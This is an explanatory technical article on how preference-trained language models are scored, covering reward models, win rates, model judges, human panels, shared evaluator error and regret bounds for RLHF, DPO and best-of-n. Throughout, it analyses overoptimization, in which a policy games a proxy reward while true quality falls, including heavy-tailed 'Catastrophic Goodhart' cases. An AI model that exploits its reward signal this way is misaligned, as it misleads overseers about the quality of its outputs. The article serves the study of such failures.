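# Model judges and human win rates as stand-ins for the true reward in preference training

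## How preference-trained models are scored

In preference training, people, or models in their place, pick the better of two responses to the same prompt. Training then makes the language model more likely to give responses like the preferred ones. The best-known form is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and most chat assistants have been trained with some version of it.

The designers of a preference-trained model want it to have some quality, such as being helpful and accurate. That quality is the true reward, and nobody observes it directly. Training instead optimizes a training reward, which is a score or preference signal. Researchers then score the result with a reference evaluator, which is whatever the experiment treats as the truth. A training run can raise both the training reward and the reference evaluator's score without changing the true reward.

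### From comparisons to a reward

In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues set out the procedure that later work adopted. They sampled pairs of summaries of Reddit posts and paid labelers to pick the better summary in each pair. They trained a second network, the reward model, to predict the labelers' choices. Then they used reinforcement learning to train the summarizing model to produce summaries that the reward model scored highly. They released a dataset of 64,832 comparisons.

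Each record in such a dataset consists of a prompt, two responses and a label for the preferred one. The label doesn't measure how good either response is. The RLHF Book, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, notes that the preferred response only has to be better than the alternative shown, and that both may be wrong.

Getting a number out of these orderings takes an assumption about how people choose. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, which gives every response y to a prompt x a reward r(x, y) and makes the probability of a preference depend on the difference between two rewards:

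P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

If two responses have equal rewards, the predicted chance that the first is preferred is 50%. If the first response's reward is higher by 1, the chance is about 73%, and if it is higher by 2, about 88%. The prediction depends only on the difference, so adding the same amount to the reward of every response to a prompt doesn't change it, and a reward of 3.2 means nothing by itself. To set a zero point, Stiennon and colleagues shifted their scores so that the human-written reference summaries averaged 0.

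Researchers fit the reward model by choosing the parameters that make the recorded labels most probable, which means minimizing the average of −log σ(r(preferred) − r(rejected)) over the dataset. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) describes the labels as coming from a latent reward, r*, that researchers cannot access. This r* is the quantity that would explain the labelers' choices, so it matches the true reward only if labelers choose by the quality the designers want.

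The language model in training is called the policy: a distribution over responses to each prompt. Reinforcement learning looks for the policy that maximizes

expected reward − β × KL(policy ‖ starting policy)

The second term is the KL divergence, which measures how far the policy has moved from where it began. It is the average, over responses drawn from the new policy, of the logarithm of the ratio of each response's new probability to its old one. An unchanged policy has a KL divergence of zero, and β sets how heavily the objective penalizes moving away. According to Stiennon and colleagues, the penalty keeps the policy from collapsing onto a single kind of output and keeps its outputs close to those on which the reward model learned. The best policy under this objective multiplies the starting probability of each response by e^(r/β) and rescales, so that high-reward responses become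 more common.

In direct preference optimization (DPO), Rafailov and colleagues solve that relation for the reward, which equals β times the log ratio of the new probability to the old, plus a term that depends only on the prompt. That term cancels out of the Bradley-Terry formula, so researchers can fit the policy directly to the preference pairs with a classification loss, without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning.

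These methods optimize a stand-in for the true reward, whether or not they use a separate reward model. Under Goodhart's law, a measure loses its value as a measure once people optimize for it. Overoptimization is the stage at which the training reward still rises while the reference evaluator's score falls. Lambert's *Over-Optimization and RLHF's Bad Reputation*, a lecture from his course on RLHF, distinguishes it from ordinary overfitting. An overfitted model does well on its training examples but badly on new examples of the same task. An overoptimized policy gets better at earning reward even on new prompts, and the problem is what the reward measures. Testing the policy on more held-out prompts with the same reward model will therefore not expose overoptimization.

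### Best-of-n

There is a way to optimize a reward without any training: draw n responses to a prompt and keep the one that the reward scores highest. This is best-of-n, and OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law* recommends it for experiments because it is easy to analyze. A larger n means more optimization, and the literature commonly measures the amount with a formula:

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

For n = 16, the KL divergence of best-of-n is 2.77 − 0.94, or about 1.84 nats (the unit under natural logarithms). Because the divergence grows logarithmically, increasing it further takes a much larger n. OpenAI reported that reinforcement learning on tasks such as summarization typically reached about 10 nats before the true objective began to fall, and best-of-n would need an n of about 60,000 to reach the same divergence.

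Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that the formula, which many papers had assumed was exact, is an upper bound. Their counterexample is a model with only two possible responses, each with probability one half. Even if best-of-n always returns the better response, the divergence is only log 2, about 0.69, while the formula's value keeps growing with n. The formula is close when each response is improbable and n is modest, so that the n draws rarely repeat. This is usually true of long free-form answers but may not be true of short ones.

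The same paper shows that best-of-n beats a single draw from the starting policy at most n/(n+1) of the time when the same reward is used to select the response and pick the winner. For n = 16 the bound is 94%. With long, varied responses, best-of-n comes close to this bound under any reward, even one that assigns scores at random, because the highest of sixteen scores will nearly always exceed one fresh score. A high win rate under the selecting reward is therefore no evidence of quality, and a reference evaluator has to supply information that the training reward did not.

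### Win rate and its baseline

The 94% is a win rate, the most common measure in this field. A win rate is the share of paired comparisons in which an evaluator prefers the tested model's response to a baseline's. In AlpacaEval, a widely used automatic benchmark, the tested model answers 805 instructions, and the software pairs each answer with a fixed baseline model's answer to the same instruction. A language model then picks the better answer from each pair, presented in random order. A pair of identical answers counts as half a win, and the win rate is the average over all instructions.

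A win rate can't be interpreted without knowing the baseline. Suppose, for simplicity, that every response from a given model has the same reward. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a model that beats baseline B 60% of the time has a reward higher than B's by log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. If B beats a weaker baseline C 70% of the time, B's reward is about 0.85 higher than C's. The tested model's reward is then about 1.25 higher than C's, so replacing B with C raises its predicted win rate to about 78%, even though the tested model hasn't changed. *Preference learning made easy* (Zhang and Ranganath, 2025) uses this calculation to show how much the Bradley-Terry model assumes.

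The same gain in reward also changes the win rate by different amounts, depending on where the win rate starts. A gain of 0.41 raises a 50% win rate to 60%, but it raises a 95% win rate by less than two percentage points.

Real models perform unevenly across prompts, so the win rate and the average reward can lead to opposite conclusions. For example, a model might win 70% of the time against the baseline on four prompts in five, but give such a bad answer on the fifth that it wins only 1% of the time. Its win rate is 56%, which looks like an improvement on the baseline. But converting each prompt's win rate into a reward difference and then averaging puts the model 0.24 below the baseline. Both calculations are correct, but they weigh rare, very bad answers differently, and a paper that reports only the win rate has in effect chosen to count such an answer as one more loss.

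Zhang and Ranganath still make a strong case for win rates. They require a score to rise with the probability of winning a comparison and to weight each comparison by how often its prompt and responses occur. Only a win rate, or the average of some increasing function of the preference probability, meets both requirements. Average reward meets them if the Bradley-Terry model holds, but otherwise may not. Their proof takes the source of the preferences as given, so it shows only that a win rate is faithful to the evaluator, human or model, that produced them.

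In practice, evaluators' preferences often violate the Bradley-Terry model. An evaluator may prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, and no assignment of rewards can reproduce that. *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) documents such cycles in language models' verdicts and finds that the ranking of models then depends on the baseline they are compared with. In *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection*, Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues (2026) tried 22 models as the baseline on the 750 prompts of the Arena-Hard v2.0 benchmark. With DeepSeek-V3 as the evaluator, they compared each resulting ranking with one built from human votes. The correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and around 0 for unrelated ones, was 0.58 with Qwen3 32B as the baseline and 0.32 with OpenAI's o3, the strongest model in the set. The correlation was lower with o3 because it beat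 every other model on about 500 of the 750 prompts, and a prompt on which all the other models lose doesn't help rank them. The choice of baseline affected the results about as much as the choice of evaluator.

### Four kinds of reference evaluator

Nearly every experiment in this field uses one of four reference evaluators: a gold reward model, a model judge, a human panel or an answer key. Their costs differ by orders of magnitude, which explains much of how researchers choose among them.

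A gold reward model is a reward model whose scores researchers treat as the true reward in an experiment. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used one because human preference data was too expensive for the measurements they wanted. In place of humans, their gold model labeled the comparisons used to train smaller reward models, then scored the policies optimized against those models. Once the gold model is trained, each score takes one pass through a network, so researchers can grade thousands of responses at every stage of a run. They also know the true reward exactly within the experiment. The set-up doesn't show whether that reward resembles anything a person wants.

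A model judge is a language model prompted to score a response or pick the better of two. According to AlpacaEval's documentation, when its maintainers validated their judges, 1,000 comparisons cost $300 and took about ten hours with crowdworkers, compared with $13.60 and 24 minutes with GPT-4. Those prices are old, but they show why the practice spread. LMSYS's *From Live Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* (2024) lists the cost of evaluating one model as $10 to $25 on the benchmarks that use a model judge, and as "Very High" on Chatbot Arena, LMSYS's own site, where the public votes. A model judge also needs no recruitment, and anyone with access to the same model version can rerun it, which is a large part of why papers on new training methods so often report GPT-4 win rates. AlpacaEval's maintainers recommend their judge for quick checks during development, but warn against letting it replace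 human evaluation in high-stakes decisions such as whether to release a model.

Human panels are the most expensive judges and the closest to the people the model is meant to serve. Stiennon and colleagues needed thousands of labeler hours to collect their training data. The researchers also spent much of their own time writing detailed instructions, answering questions in a shared chat room and tracking how often labelers agreed with them. Few academic groups can pay for that, so human studies in papers on training methods tend to be small. Human judgments are also a proxy. In its account of Goodhart's law, OpenAI acknowledges that even human preferences can miss what people really care about, but sets the problem aside.

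An answer key is a set of independently checkable correct answers. In *Efficient Best-of-N Policy Evaluation for Inference-Time Alignment*, Schweisthal, Wang and colleagues (2026) used one for GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics problems. They stored 512 responses to each of 1,319 test problems, used a reward model to choose among them by best-of-n, and counted how often the chosen response was right. As n grew, the reward model's score kept rising, while accuracy peaked and then fell. Checking an answer against a key takes almost no effort and doesn't depend on anyone's taste. But somebody has to write the key, and none exists for most of what people ask of a chat assistant, such as advice, a summary or a letter. Even in mathematics, a key measures only correctness, and a right answer can come with an explanation that no pupil could follow.

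### What "improved quality" refers to

When a paper reports that a method "improved quality", readers need to know which quantity rose and how it relates to the true reward. Stiennon and colleagues provide unusually full evidence on both. Their headline measure is a win rate, with hired labelers as the reference evaluator and the original posters' own summaries as the baseline. Labelers preferred the summaries of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on human feedback to the posters' summaries 61% of the time. A model ten times as large, trained only to imitate such summaries, had a win rate of 43%.

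The paper also says the researchers wanted summaries that were as good as possible by their own judgment. They hired labelers because they could not make all the comparisons themselves, so the reward model stood in for the labelers, who stood in for the researchers. The team checked the labelers' judgments against the researchers' and found that they agreed on 77% of a sample of comparisons, about as often as researchers agreed with one another (73%). The team also checked whether length explained the trained models' gain, since those models wrote longer summaries. Controlling for length took about five points off their win rate against the reference summaries, leaving a somewhat smaller gain in quality as judged by the labelers.

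## What one imperfect evaluator can show about another

When Stiennon and colleagues checked their labelers' judgments against their own, they compared one imperfect evaluator with another. Most evidence in this field has the same form. For example, GPT-4 win rates are used to evaluate a model trained on a reward model's scores, and a gold reward model is used to score a policy trained against a smaller reward model. How much such a comparison shows about the true reward depends on whether the two evaluators make the same mistakes.

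### Noise and shared error

Suppose each response to a prompt has a true reward U, and that the training reward P and the reference evaluator J both measure it with error:

P = U + S + a

J = U + S + b

S is the error that both evaluators share. For example, if both overrate confident answers, S is high for those answers. Each evaluator also has its own separate error, a for one and b for the other. All four quantities are independent of one another and average to zero over the starting policy's responses.

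Now apply best-of-n with P as the selecting reward. If the quantities follow normal (Gaussian) distributions, the expected value of U or J for a given P is P multiplied by a constant, which is the covariance with P divided by the variance of P. The highest of n values of P lies on average m standard deviations above the mean, and m is about 1.77 for n = 16. The expected gains are therefore:

gain in U = m × Var(U) / √Var(P)

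gain in J = m × (Var(U) + Var(S)) / √Var(P)

The error b appears in neither formula because selecting on P does not affect it. S raises J because a response with a high S is more likely to be selected. Gao, Schulman and Hilton used the same regression for a single proxy with independent noise.

Suppose U has a variance of 1, and S, a and b each have a variance of 0.5. P then has a variance of 2, and the selected response has an average P of 1.77 × 1.41, or about 2.50. U accounts for half of P's variance, so the true reward rises by half of that, 1.25. S and a rise by about 0.62 each. J rises by the gain in U plus the gain in S, about 1.87, so it overstates the true gain by half. A researcher who distrusted P and checked it against J would see the gain shrink from 2.50 to 1.87, and might conclude that the check had removed the inflation, when it had removed only the part due to a.

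More data won't fix this, because the ratio of the two gains is 1 + Var(S)/Var(U), which depends on neither n nor the number of prompts. Averaging over 1,000 prompts would estimate the mean of J to within about 0.1, but that mean is the wrong value. A more accurate J doesn't help either if the improvement only removes b, since the gain in J = U + S would still be 1.87.

If we replace the reference evaluator with J = U + b, where b has variance 1, the new evaluator is exactly as noisy as the old one but shares no error with P.

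| | J = U + S + b | J = U + b |
|---|---|---|
| Variance of J's error | 1 | 1 |
| How often J picks the truly better of two random responses | 75% | 75% |
| How often J and P pick the same response | 77% | 67% |
| Gain in J when P selects from 16 (true gain 1.25) | 1.87 | 1.25 |

The two evaluators are equally accurate, but only the one with independent errors measures the gain correctly. Independence of errors matters more than accuracy when measuring a gain after selection. In the table, the evaluator that shares S agrees with P more often than either of them agrees with the truth, so high agreement can result from S. A researcher who chose a reference evaluator for its agreement with the reward model would pick the worse one.

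Shared error can inflate some methods' results more than others, which does more harm than inflating them all equally. Suppose one training method raises U by 1.0 and leaves S unchanged, while another raises U by 0.7 and S by 0.6. The evaluator that shares S scores the second method higher, 1.3 to 1.0. Given enough prompts, an evaluator with independent errors scores the first higher, however noisy it is.

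### Where the Gaussian model breaks down

In this model U keeps rising with n, so the model can't produce the decline in accuracy that Schweisthal and colleagues saw on school mathematics. One explanation for such declines is that large errors are more common than they would be under a normal distribution. In *Whether or Where?*, Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026) analyzed best-of-n selection when the true reward is bounded and the error is independent of it. An extreme score can come from a very good response or from a very large error. Under normal errors, large errors become rare so quickly that a good response is the likelier explanation, and the selected quality approaches the best available. Under Laplace errors, whose tails shrink only exponentially, quality rises to a plateau. With still heavier tails, an extreme score is almost no evidence of quality, and the selected response is no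 better on average than a random one.

Training can fail more abruptly when the reward's errors are heavy-tailed. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that a policy can then earn an arbitrarily high training reward while its KL divergence stays near zero and its true reward doesn't improve. The policy only has to produce a response with an enormous error very occasionally, which adds little divergence. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) shows that best-of-n avoids this severe form of failure if the tails are lighter than a power law, though the quality of the selected response can still fall back to average as n grows.

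Which error is shared matters more when errors have heavy tails. If a is heavy-tailed, a reference evaluator with independent errors will show that quality has stalled. If S is heavy-tailed, J rises with P, and the overstatement can exceed half.

The evidence on real reward models is fairly reassuring about tails. Kwa and colleagues scored 16,000 responses from a Llama chat model with an open reward model and found that the scores were roughly normally distributed. Gui and colleagues tested learned reward models on tasks with checkable answers, using pools of n = 32 responses per prompt, and found few failures in the tail, all in code generation. But pools this small can't rule out failures at larger n. In their simulations, one error distribution that must eventually lower quality had not yet done so at n = 512.

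They also found a failure that can occur without heavy tails. If a reward model's errors are larger on bad responses than on good ones, the highest scores come from bad responses, and best-of-n can do worse than picking at random. In one simulation of this failure, the reward still had a ranking accuracy of 83%.

The model also assumes that the distribution of errors stays the same when the policy changes. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) defines a proxy by its correlation with the true reward under a starting policy, and that correlation can disappear once training changes the policy. In its traffic example, higher average speed goes with shorter commutes under typical human driving, yet a policy that optimized the proxy earned a lower true reward than the human drivers. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022) measured the correlation in four simulated environments and found it lower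 for trained policies than for early ones. Policies exploited the proxy even though the correlation stayed positive in all but one environment. A judge's agreement with people on ordinary responses is therefore weak evidence about its errors on responses that training has pushed toward a high reward.

The calculation used average scores, but most papers report win rates. In the worked example, the selected response truly beats a fresh draw from the starting policy about 83% of the time. The evaluator that shares S gives a win rate of about 85%, and the one with independent errors gives about 74%. Independent noise cancels out of an average score, but it pulls a win rate toward 50% because it turns more wins into losses than losses into wins. With these numbers, the noise in the evaluator that shares S happens to offset most of the effect of its shared error. A win rate near 100% also barely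 changes in response to either real gains or an overstatement of them.

### What a second proxy is good for

Proxies can still be useful despite these problems. Scientists often can't directly observe what they want to measure, so they learn about it by comparing instruments that fail in different ways. *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix* (Campbell and Fiske, 1959) built a method for psychological tests on this idea. It distinguished reliability, which is agreement between very similar ways of measuring a trait, from validity, which is agreement between "maximally different methods". Comparing the results of two prompts given to the same model judge tests reliability, while comparing a model judge with an answer key comes much closer to testing validity.

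Campbell and Fiske's method is to measure several traits in several ways, then check whether different measurements of the same trait agree more than measurements of different traits do. Their example of failure comes from older data on schoolchildren. Classmates' ratings of courtesy and honesty had a correlation of 0.74, but the courtesy ratings had a correlation of only 0.13 with a word-association test of courtesy, so the ratings mostly reflected the method. A similar check for model judges would have a judge and a human panel each rate accuracy and tone. If the judge's accuracy ratings correlate more with its own tone ratings than with the panel's accuracy ratings, they probably contain a large error specific to the judge.

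Meteorologists make the same distinction when they check winds estimated from satellite images. *Distilling deep optical flow stereo methods to retrieve dense three-dimensional wind fields* (2026) uses weather balloons as one reference, though they can drift more than 50 km as they rise. It also uses ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather, but cautions that ERA5 is built partly from balloon readings and an existing satellite wind product, so it isn't statistically independent of either. Agreement between ERA5 and the balloons is therefore weaker evidence than it would be if the two were independent.

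A reference evaluator can be informative even if it shares some error with the training reward. In the worked example, two thirds of the rise in J was real. A fall in J can be more convincing than a rise. If J falls while P rises, then U + S has fallen, unless a change in J's own errors explains the drop. Training on P tends to push S up, so U has probably fallen by more than J has. However, the size of S is hard to know.

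### What a panel of judges cannot reveal

An obvious remedy is to use many judges. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, proved what that can achieve. Suppose each of k judges makes a shared error c and an independent error u of its own. They measure disagreement as the average squared distance between each judge's score and the panel's mean score. Then:

variance of the panel's average error = Var(c) + Var(u)/k

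expected disagreement = Var(u) × (k − 1)/k

Adding judges shrinks the second term of the average error but not the first. Disagreement depends only on u, so judges can agree closely and still be badly wrong. With the variances in the worked example, when a single judge selects from 16 responses, its scores overstate the gain by 100%. Averaging the scores of ten judges reduces the overstatement to 55%, and adding more judges cannot bring it below 50%.

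No analysis of the scores alone can recover the shared error. The judges' scores would be identical whether a confident tone was part of quality or was irrelevant to it but earned the same bonus from every judge. The difference between P and J is a − b, which contains neither U nor S.

Afrin and Shihab also bounded how much the panel overrates the selected response. If the errors have tails no heavier than a Gaussian's, the expected overstatement is at most √(2v log n), apart from any constant offset for the prompt. Here v bounds the spread of the panel's average error, and for Gaussian errors it can be set to the variance. The bound grows slowly, by about 12% when n doubles from 16 to 32, but it is loose. For ten judges in the worked example, it is about 1.75, while the actual overstatement is about 0.78. Calculating it also requires v, which can't be determined from the panel's scores alone.

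Estimating v takes an outside measure of quality, which the paper calls an anchor. If the anchor is noisy, subtracting it from every judge's score adds the same noise to every judge's apparent error, where it can't be distinguished from error the judges share. Two anchors solve this if their errors are independent of each other and of the judges' errors. But on GSM8K, with the answer key as one anchor and a held-out reward model as the other, in all 855 settings the resulting guarantee was too wide to be informative. A useful estimate would have needed about 100,000 pairs of responses, and only 80 were available. The rank correlation between two learned anchors was 0.42 on GSM8K and −0.21 on open-ended prompts, where an anchor would be most valuable because there is no answer key.

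Averaging helped somewhat. Across 120 test problems, a panel of five judges selected a correct answer 2.8 percentage points more often than single judges did on average, with an interval from 0.3 to 5.8. The model that wrote the answers was weak, and only 3% of them were correct, so the size of the benefit may be different for stronger models.

Measurements suggest that judges share a large part of their errors. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, estimated that nine judges from seven model families carried about as much information as two independent ones on tasks about how sentences relate. When all nine agreed, they matched the human majority 90.9% of the time, while independent judges of the same accuracy would have done so 99.99% of the time. Greater accuracy does not make judges independent. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found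 an average error correlation of 0.56 among three frontier judges from different companies, each 91% to 93% accurate, compared with 0.20 among five much less accurate open models. The frontier judges' majority vote was still right 93.3% of the time, slightly more often than that of a mixed panel with far less correlated errors. Accuracy can therefore matter more than independence when judges label a fixed set of responses, but it offers less protection when a policy has trained against a judge that makes the same errors.

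### Independence of judge and system

In *LLM-Judge-as-a-System* (2026), Dietz argues for a stricter standard from information retrieval. She calls independence between the judge and the system it scores "the precondition for non-circular meta-evaluation", meaning evaluation of the judge itself. Her analogy is BM25, a standard search formula. If researchers defined the relevant documents as BM25's top 20 results, BM25 would get a perfect score, but that wouldn't make it a perfect search engine.

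Dietz's position paper mainly describes how a judge loses its independence over time. Researchers validate a judge by showing that it ranks existing systems as people do. Developers then build the judge into new systems, to rerank documents or filter training data, and human assessments confirm that this often improves them. But the validation covered only systems that didn't contain the judge. As more systems include it, its scores increasingly measure whether a system has access to it. Dietz therefore wants fresh human judgments of current systems in every evaluation cycle, and treats a judge's scores as extrapolations beyond the conditions under which people last checked it.

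Calling independence a precondition is a stronger claim than the shared-error model supports. Campbell and Fiske treated independence as a matter of degree, and in the model a small S produces only a small overstatement. But Dietz's point about time makes it hard to assume that S is small, because a variance measured on last year's systems may not hold for systems built around the judge.

She exempts human judgment from the problem because developers can't embed it in a system as a reusable component in the same way. That reason is weaker in preference training, where a reward model is an attempt to embed human judgment in almost exactly that way. If labelers consistently reward a confident tone, the reward model learns to reward it too, and a new panel of similar labelers with the same instructions will share the error. Stiennon and colleagues' win rates are open to this problem because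 hired labelers both provided the training preferences and judged the results.

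## What regret and convergence theorems guarantee when the reference reward is a model

The main theorems on preference training assume an exact version of Stiennon and colleagues' setup, in which the same reward function generates the labels and scores the learned policy. They show that, with enough data, the policy scores close to the best possible under that function. Whether the policy is good in any other sense depends on who or what labeled the data.

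### The common form

A typical theorem starts with n comparisons whose labels follow the Bradley-Terry model with a reward r* that the learner never sees. The learner produces a policy, and the theorem limits its regret: the expected r* of a comparison policy minus the expected r* of the learned policy. The comparison policy can be the best one possible or any other policy that the designers would be glad to match. Leaving out logarithms, the limit usually looks like this:

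regret ≤ K × √(C / n)

K depends on the range of r*, the size of the class of functions the learner can fit, and the confidence level required of the guarantee. The theorems also assume realizability, meaning that r* belongs to that class. If no setting of the network's weights reproduces r*, the learner can only approach the closest available fit as data increase, and some regret can remain however large n is.

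C measures coverage, or how well the data represent the comparison policy's responses. In *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024) take each response from the comparison policy, divide its probability under that policy by its probability under the starting policy, which generated the data, and average these ratios. If the two policies are the same, C is 1. If the comparison policy always gives a response that the starting policy gives 1% of the time, C is 100, and reaching the same regret takes a hundred times as many comparisons as when C is 1. For a fixed C, halving the regret takes four times as many comparisons.

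In the best theorems, C depends only on how well the data cover the comparison policy. Weaker methods need data that cover every policy they might choose. This requirement is much harder to satisfy, because a policy can shift during training toward responses that rarely appear in the data.

### Three ways to allow for thin data

*Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023) studies the simplest case, in which r* is a weighted sum, with unknown weights, of d known features of the prompt and response, such as those a pretrained language model computes just before its last layer. Maximum likelihood, the standard fitting method, estimates the weights well in the directions that the data cover. But a policy that always picks the response with the highest fitted reward can still do badly. The paper constructs a case with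 four responses in which this policy's expected regret is at least 0.1 for every n above 1. When a response appears in few comparisons, its fitted reward may be far too high, and picking the maximum favors responses whose rewards are overestimated.

Their remedy is a pessimistic learner, which finds the weights that are plausible given the data, scores each policy by its lowest expected reward under any of those weights, and chooses the policy with the highest score. In the same four-response case, the pessimistic policy's regret falls as 1/√n. Zhu and colleagues proved that, under their coverage condition, no method can improve on the √(d/n) rate by more than a constant factor.

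This algorithm is hard to run on a neural network because nobody can compute the network's set of plausible weights. Liu, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF*, found a form that is easy to run. It looks for the policy that does best against an adversarial reward function, which fits the labels while giving the policy as little reward as possible. If r* is realizable and the data cover the comparison policy, the regret falls as 1/√n. In practice, the method adds an imitation term, the supervised loss on the preferred responses, to direct preference optimization (DPO).

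An example with three responses, a, b and c, whose rewards are 1, 0.5 and 0, shows why the imitation term is needed. The only comparison in the data has a beating b. The DPO loss depends only on the ratio of b's probability to a's, so any policy that never gives b and sometimes gives a minimizes it. One such policy gives the worthless response c half the time. The imitation term favors giving a, so adding it rules out that policy.

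The proof that this practical version inherits the guarantee also assumes, roughly, that mixing two reward functions in the class gives another function in the class. Huang and colleagues object that language models don't satisfy this condition, and report a counterexample in which the method fails without it. They also reject the common view, which Zhu and colleagues partly share, that the usual KL penalty supplies the necessary pessimism.

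The illustration again has four responses. The starting policy gives a safe response, with a reward of 0.5, half the time. Two rare responses each have a probability of 1/(2n). One has a reward of 1 and the other 0, and the learner has to find out from the labels which is which. The fourth response has a reward of 0 and takes up the remaining probability. With n = 100, about 13% of datasets contain neither rare response. Those datasets have no labels showing which rare response is better, so the fit may favor the one with a reward of 0.

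Suppose it does, and β is 0.1. The paper's formulas imply that DPO then gives the worthless rare response about 60% of the time, for an expected reward of 0.20. The starting policy gets 0.26, and always giving the safe response gets 0.5. Increasing β helps, but even the best β leaves a regret of about 0.08.

Huang and colleagues' own method, chi-squared preference optimization, changes one line of DPO, replacing the logarithm of the ratio between a response's new and old probabilities with the ratio plus its logarithm. This adds a penalty on the average ratio, which is the coverage coefficient of the learned policy. With rewards between 0 and 1 and β = 0.1, the best policy under a KL penalty can make a response up to e^10, or about 22,000, times as likely as before. The combined penalty lowers that limit to 11 times. In the example, the method puts only about 3% of its probability on the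 wrong response, and its regret is about 0.03. They prove that the method's regret falls as √(C/n), where C describes only the comparison policy, without assuming the mixing condition.

These results describe how fast regret falls, but they predict its size poorly. The bound in Liu and colleagues' theorem includes the factor (1 + e^R)², where R is the range of the reward. A range of 5, enough for the best response to beat the worst 99.3% of the time, makes this factor about 22,000. One of their training datasets has about 60,000 prompts. With that many comparisons and the unknown factors set to 1, the bound is more than 50, although regret can never exceed 5. Huang and colleagues consider such exponential factors intrinsic to the Bradley-Terry model. Labels provide little information about the size of a large difference in reward, since a response that wins 99% of the time and one that wins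 99.9% produce almost the same data.

The guarantee also depends on the prompts, because Liu and colleagues show that the bound grows by the largest factor by which any prompt is more common than it was in training. They argue that their training data covered AlpacaEval's prompts by plotting both sets in two dimensions. The underlying representation has 1,536 dimensions, so sets that overlap in the plot can still differ in ways that matter for the bound.

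### From the labeler's reward to the true reward

Liu and colleagues' proof uses only the probabilities of the labels, so it doesn't require a human labeler, even though they call r* the human reward. Zhu and colleagues note that reinforcement learning from AI feedback follows the same procedure, except that another model labels the preferences. When a model judge provides the labels, the theorem holds unchanged, with r* as the judge's reward. It bounds regret under that reward and has no term for the difference between the judge's reward and the true reward.

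Suppose a judge adds 0.3 to the score of any answer with a confident tone. A careful answer has a true reward of 0.6, and a confident one has a true reward of 0.4, which the judge raises to 0.7. As the number of comparisons n grows, the learned policy comes to give the confident answer every time. Its regret under r*, the judge's reward, is then zero, as the theorem guarantees, but its true regret is 0.2. Pessimism doesn't help, because it discounts responses that are rare in the data, and both answers are common.

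To say anything about the true reward, a researcher needs a second step that limits the judge's error. The simplest version assumes that the judge's reward and the true reward differ by at most e on every response. The comparison policy's expected true reward is then at most e above its expected reward under the judge, and the learned policy's is at most e below. Subtracting gives:

true regret ≤ judge regret + 2e

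The factor of 2 is necessary. Suppose the judge gives two responses the same score, but the true reward is e above that score for one and e below it for the other. A policy that gives the worse response has no regret under the judge but a true regret of 2e.

Some differences between the two rewards are harmless. If a judge scores every answer to medical questions two points too high, the extra points appear in both policies' averages and cancel. So does any error that depends only on the prompt, so e needs to measure only what remains after removing the best offset for each prompt. The units also need to match. A judge whose reward is twice the true reward ranks all policies correctly, and its regret is twice the true regret, even though the raw difference between the two rewards may be large.

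The inequality can be used to compare cheap judge labels with expensive human ones. Suppose that people's preferences are the target and that K × √C is 20 for both kinds of label. With 10,000 human comparisons, the regret is at most 0.2. With a million judge comparisons, it is at most 0.02 + 2e, because a hundred times as much data divides the first term by ten but doesn't change the second. The judge's labels give the better guarantee only if e is below 0.09. The theorems provide no way to estimate e, because the judge's labels contain no information about it.

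### When the judge is accurate only on average

No judge comes within 0.1 of the truth on every possible response. At best, an audit can show that its error is small on average over a sample. Let e now be the root-mean-square error over the starting policy's responses: the square root of the average squared difference between the judge's reward and the true reward. Training changes how often each response occurs, and it can make the responses with the largest errors more common. The Cauchy-Schwarz inequality limits the damage:

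average error under a policy ≤ e × √(C of that policy)

true regret ≤ judge regret + e × (√C of the comparison policy + √C of the learned policy)

For best-of-n, C is at most n, because drawing n responses and keeping one can make no response more than n times as likely. If e = 0.1 and n = 64, the learned policy's error term can be as large as 0.1 × √64 = 0.8, which is most of the range on a reward scale from 0 to 1. Calculating C exactly gives at most n²/(2n − 1), about 32 here, which reduces the limit to 0.57. With the starting policy as the comparison (C = 1), the gain measured by the judge would still have to exceed 0.67 before the inequality guaranteed any true improvement.

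An error of this size can occur. Suppose a judge scores 63 of every 64 responses correctly but gives the rest, whose true reward is 0.2, the top score of 1. Its root-mean-square error is 0.1, and its average error is only about 0.01. If no other response gets the top score, best-of-64 returns an overrated response whenever the sample contains one, which happens about 63% of the time. Averaged over all samples, the judge therefore overstates the selected response's reward by about 0.51. An audit of 100 random responses would include no overrated responses about one time in five.

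*Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) analyzes best-of-n in these terms. It separates the true reward from the reward model that selects the response and makes no assumption about the source of the reward model's error, so its results apply to a judge's mistakes as well as to the effects of too little data. It shows that, apart from constants, best-of-n's regret is at most the sum of two terms. One is roughly C/n, where C describes the comparison policy. This term shrinks with n because a larger sample is more likely to contain a response as good as the comparison policy's. The other term, e√n, grows with n and is the one that gave 0.8 above.

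Huang and colleagues construct cases in which the regret of best-of-n grows at this rate, up to logarithms, so a tighter proof couldn't remove the growth. Even with the best choice of n, the regret can remain of the order of e^(2/3), so an average error of 0.001 can lead to a regret of around 0.01. They also prove that low average error in a reward model doesn't guarantee low regret, whatever method uses the model to choose a response. If C is at least 16, there is always some true reward, consistent with an average error of e, for which the regret is at least e√C/4. For e = 0.1 and C = 64, that is 0.2.

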